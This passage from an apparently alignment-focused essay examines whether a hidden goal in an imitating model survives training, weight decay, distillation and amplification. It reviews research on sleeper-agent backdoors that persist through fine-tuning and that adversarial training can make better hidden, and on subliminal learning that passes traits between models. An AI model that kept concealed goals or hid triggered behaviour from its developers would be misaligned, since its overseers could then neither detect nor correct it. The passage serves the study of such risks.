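
An idle component, such as the preference for East, doesn't slow the imitator down, because a transformer with a fixed architecture performs the same multiplications whatever its weights are. But it takes up weights and layers that the imitator could have used for something better, such as predicting afternoon traffic.

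If the imitator has spare capacity, the goal may not make its predictions any worse. Even if capacity is tight, training can't easily reuse a unit that is never active on training questions, because that unit gets no gradient towards predicting traffic either. Competition is stronger where the goal and ordinary planning use the same internal channels, because each can then interfere with the other.

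A goal that the model consults uses these channels on every question. Carlsmith roughly estimated that deciding to imitate would take 0.1% of a model's serial computation. Whether training would remove something that small depends on *slack*, the amount of waste that can survive training. He thinks a difference of 0.1% in computation, or 0.0001% in parameters, could easily be negligible compared with the noise. Stopping training a little earlier or giving the model more room to write out its reasoning might matter more. If so, neither argument is much evidence about whether the goal survives, and one's answer depends mostly on what one expected beforehand.

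Slack protects a component only from pressures that depend on its total size. Weight decay shrinks an unused weight by the same percentage whether the goal has 10,050 parameters or a billion. The premise that training tolerates small components is therefore reasonable for a dormant goal in a short fine-tuning run, but doubtful in a long run with ordinary weight decay.

Carlsmith also suggests that a model might do a task better if it has tastes and habits directed at the task itself. He compares two people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it for a payment at the end, which he will spend on paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the first to do better, though he calls the argument speculative and gives it little weight. If the argument holds for networks, a network that consults a goal would choose slightly worse routes as well as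 do extra reasoning. Developers could make these disadvantages matter more by giving models less time or computation, but the models might also be less capable.

### Accidental damage

Training keeps changing the planner and the world model, and nothing in training keeps the extra goal compatible with them. Suppose the imitator represents East as a direction in its internal activity, and the extra goal's reference to East picks up signals in that direction. If later training rotates the representation by 60 degrees, the old reference picks up only half the signal. Training will adjust the parts of the imitator that handle ordinary questions about East, because mistakes there affect its answers, but it won't correct the unused reference.

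Something similar may happen to tokens that a model never uses. The Gemma 3 models have 99 deliberately unused tokens, and *To See the Unseen* (2026) found that their embeddings are more alike than those of used tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on a symbolic reasoning task. With ordinary adjectives and letters as symbols, it reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps, but with the unused tokens it took about 5,000. They suggest the similarity between the unused tokens may explain the slower learning. An extra goal that had lost its distinct representation in this way would also be hard to use without more training.

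The expected accidental damage depends on how much the model still has to learn by imitation. A model that already imitates well changes little, so its reference to East may stay accurate. In an early round of amplification, the model's knowledge of routes changes quickly, and the reference could become useless long before weight decay removes it.

### Planted behaviours that survive further training

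To test whether hidden behaviours survive training, Hubinger and other colleagues (2024) deliberately trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better.

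These results fit the account of gradients. Training examples without the trigger produce little or no gradient to change a behaviour that is switched off. Examples that resemble the trigger can make the model recognise it more accurately, because the model learns to behave normally on them while still responding to the real trigger.

Later results are mixed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a behaviour planted during pretraining rarely appeared until clean fine-tuning taught the model its chat format. Further clean training left most of the behaviour in place, and it was stronger in larger models. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), the simplest kind of planted behaviour almost disappeared after clean fine-tuning. So a behaviour that is off during training may still not last.

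Planted behaviours are a poor stand-in for an extra goal that uses a planner, because researchers deliberately train the link between the trigger and the unwanted response. Their training texts either show the response to the trigger or describe it in ordinary prose. An extra goal that has never changed an answer has had no such training.

The response in a planted behaviour is also usually fixed, so it needs no planner and can keep working even if the model's planning changes completely. A preference for East has to stay connected to a planner that training keeps modifying. But a goal that shares a planner has fewer weights of its own, and the loss maintains the shared ones. The experiments on planted behaviours don't show which of these differences matters more. They are also weak evidence about consulted goals, because a model with a simple trigger doesn't have to reason about the unwanted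 behaviour when the trigger is absent.

### Fresh and inherited students

Distillation can produce the next imitator by continuing to train the previous one, which then keeps whatever the pressures described above haven't removed. It can also train a new network on the overseer's answers, but that network would have to acquire any preference for East from scratch.

Lee, Foote and colleagues compared these two kinds of student in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the teacher, on only the English. They then trained two students to match the teacher's outputs on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both matched the teacher almost perfectly, so their outputs did not show that one had started from the bilingual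 model.

The researchers then trained both students on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had started from the bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while the fresh student learned about as slowly as the teacher, which had never seen the language. They got the same result when the hidden ability was multiplication and division and the visible one was addition and subtraction.

In another experiment, the researchers suppressed a model's Korean by ordinary methods, then used that model as the teacher and trained a new student on its outputs. The teacher relearned Korean quickly but the student did not, so imitation had passed on the teacher's behaviour without its hidden ability.

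Lee and colleagues also tested starting points in between. They multiplied all of a suppressed model's weights by $1-\alpha$, added random noise, and then trained the damaged model to match its former outputs. The larger $\alpha$ was, the harder the hidden ability was to recover. For Korean, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 made a noticeable difference, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on filtered data, and producing it took 60% to 80% as much computation.

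The researchers report that shrinking the weights without adding noise can also work. This resembles weight decay, except that it happens all at once. An $\alpha$ of 0.6 leaves 40% of each weight, and weight decay would shrink an unused weight by the same amount in about 30,000 steps at the settings used earlier. In both cases, training restores the parts that the visible task needs and leaves the rest weak. The comparison is rough because ordinary training repairs the useful weights as they shrink, whereas here the researchers damaged the whole network before repairing any of it.

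Korean and multiplication are abilities, and the students regained them only through further training on them. A dormant goal would have to take effect without such training. The experiments therefore show that training a model to match outputs can leave a lot in its weights, but they don't show that what remains could direct a planner.

If the delivery company started from a fresh network, it would remove a preference for East that had survived only by inheritance, but not the cause of that preference. If the ring road usually makes routes through East fast, a new imitator might adopt the same rough guess early in training. Developers would also rarely start from random weights. They would more likely go back to a pretrained language model, which could already contain the goal if pretraining had produced it.

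### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A fresh student might also pick up a goal from its teacher's answers, even if those answers seem unrelated to the goal. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an effect of this kind, which they named *subliminal learning*. In their experiments, a teacher model with a preference for some animal, such as cats, wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student on the rest. The student sometimes acquired the same preference. This happened when teacher and student came from the same original model, but the researchers didn't find it between models that had started from different random weights.

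Their explanation starts from the shared initialization. A simplified version fits in two lines. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small amount $\Delta$, and let the matrix $J$ give the effect of small weight changes on the outputs used for training. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by $J\Delta$. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's weights by

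$$\delta = \eta J^\top J\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's weights therefore move towards the teacher's, or at least never away from them, regardless of what the outputs are about, so the student can also acquire other things the teacher's weights encode.

The argument covers only one training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) follows a full training run of a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still recognised 55% of real digits on average, where chance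 is 10%.

On 78% of the steps, the updates that trained the student to match the extra outputs also pointed very slightly in the direction that improved digit recognition. When the researchers removed that component from each update, digit accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the extra outputs just as well.

Researchers dispute how far this applies to language models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on to its weights. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training and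 in 13% when it was empty, compared with a baseline of 9%.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model called Pythia-160M. They also found it between models with different initial weights, though it was much weaker there when students learned from number sequences. They counted how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student, and how large the gain typically was in those cases:

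| What teacher and student shared (Pythia) | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

When students instead learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise describes full probabilities as a richer channel for passing on unwanted behaviour than sampled text. A fresh start therefore protects the imitator better if it learns only from written answers. Students very early in pretraining also seem hard to influence. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, models taken from 2,000 steps into pretraining acquired almost nothing from teachers that had trained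 for longer. Models could acquire preferences by 4,000 steps, however, so this protection may not last through a full training run.

None of this shows that a goal can pass to a fresh student without changing the teacher's outputs. The teachers' preferences did change their outputs, in ways that a person reading the numbers would miss. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. The random numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

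For a dormant goal, the simplified argument predicts no transfer at all. If $\Delta_E$ is the part of the teacher's weights that encodes the preference for East, and it has no effect on any training output, then $J\Delta_E = 0$. It follows that

$$\delta\cdot\Delta_E = \eta\,(J\Delta)\cdot(J\Delta_E) = 0,$$

so the first step doesn't move the student towards the preference. Later steps could do so by accident, but the teacher's answers would contain no signal that consistently pushed the student that way. A consulted goal that leaves every probability unchanged gives the student no signal either. If it shifts the probabilities even slightly, a student might be able to learn something about it.

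The student may also learn something too simple to serve as a planner's goal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains most of the effect as the student learning a single *steering vector*, a fixed addition to its internal activity that makes one kind of answer more likely. Such a vector could make an imitator mention East more often. It would have to act on the planner's goal input to produce good routes through East, and experiments with favourite animals don't test that.

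In amplification, a slight bias in the wording of one copy of the model might also disappear, because a person writes the final answer after reading what the copies produced. But in the version that Christiano and colleagues built, a second model learns to predict the person's decisions and then produces most of the training answers. If developers started that model and the imitator from the same pretrained weights, they would recreate the conditions in which subliminal learning is strongest.
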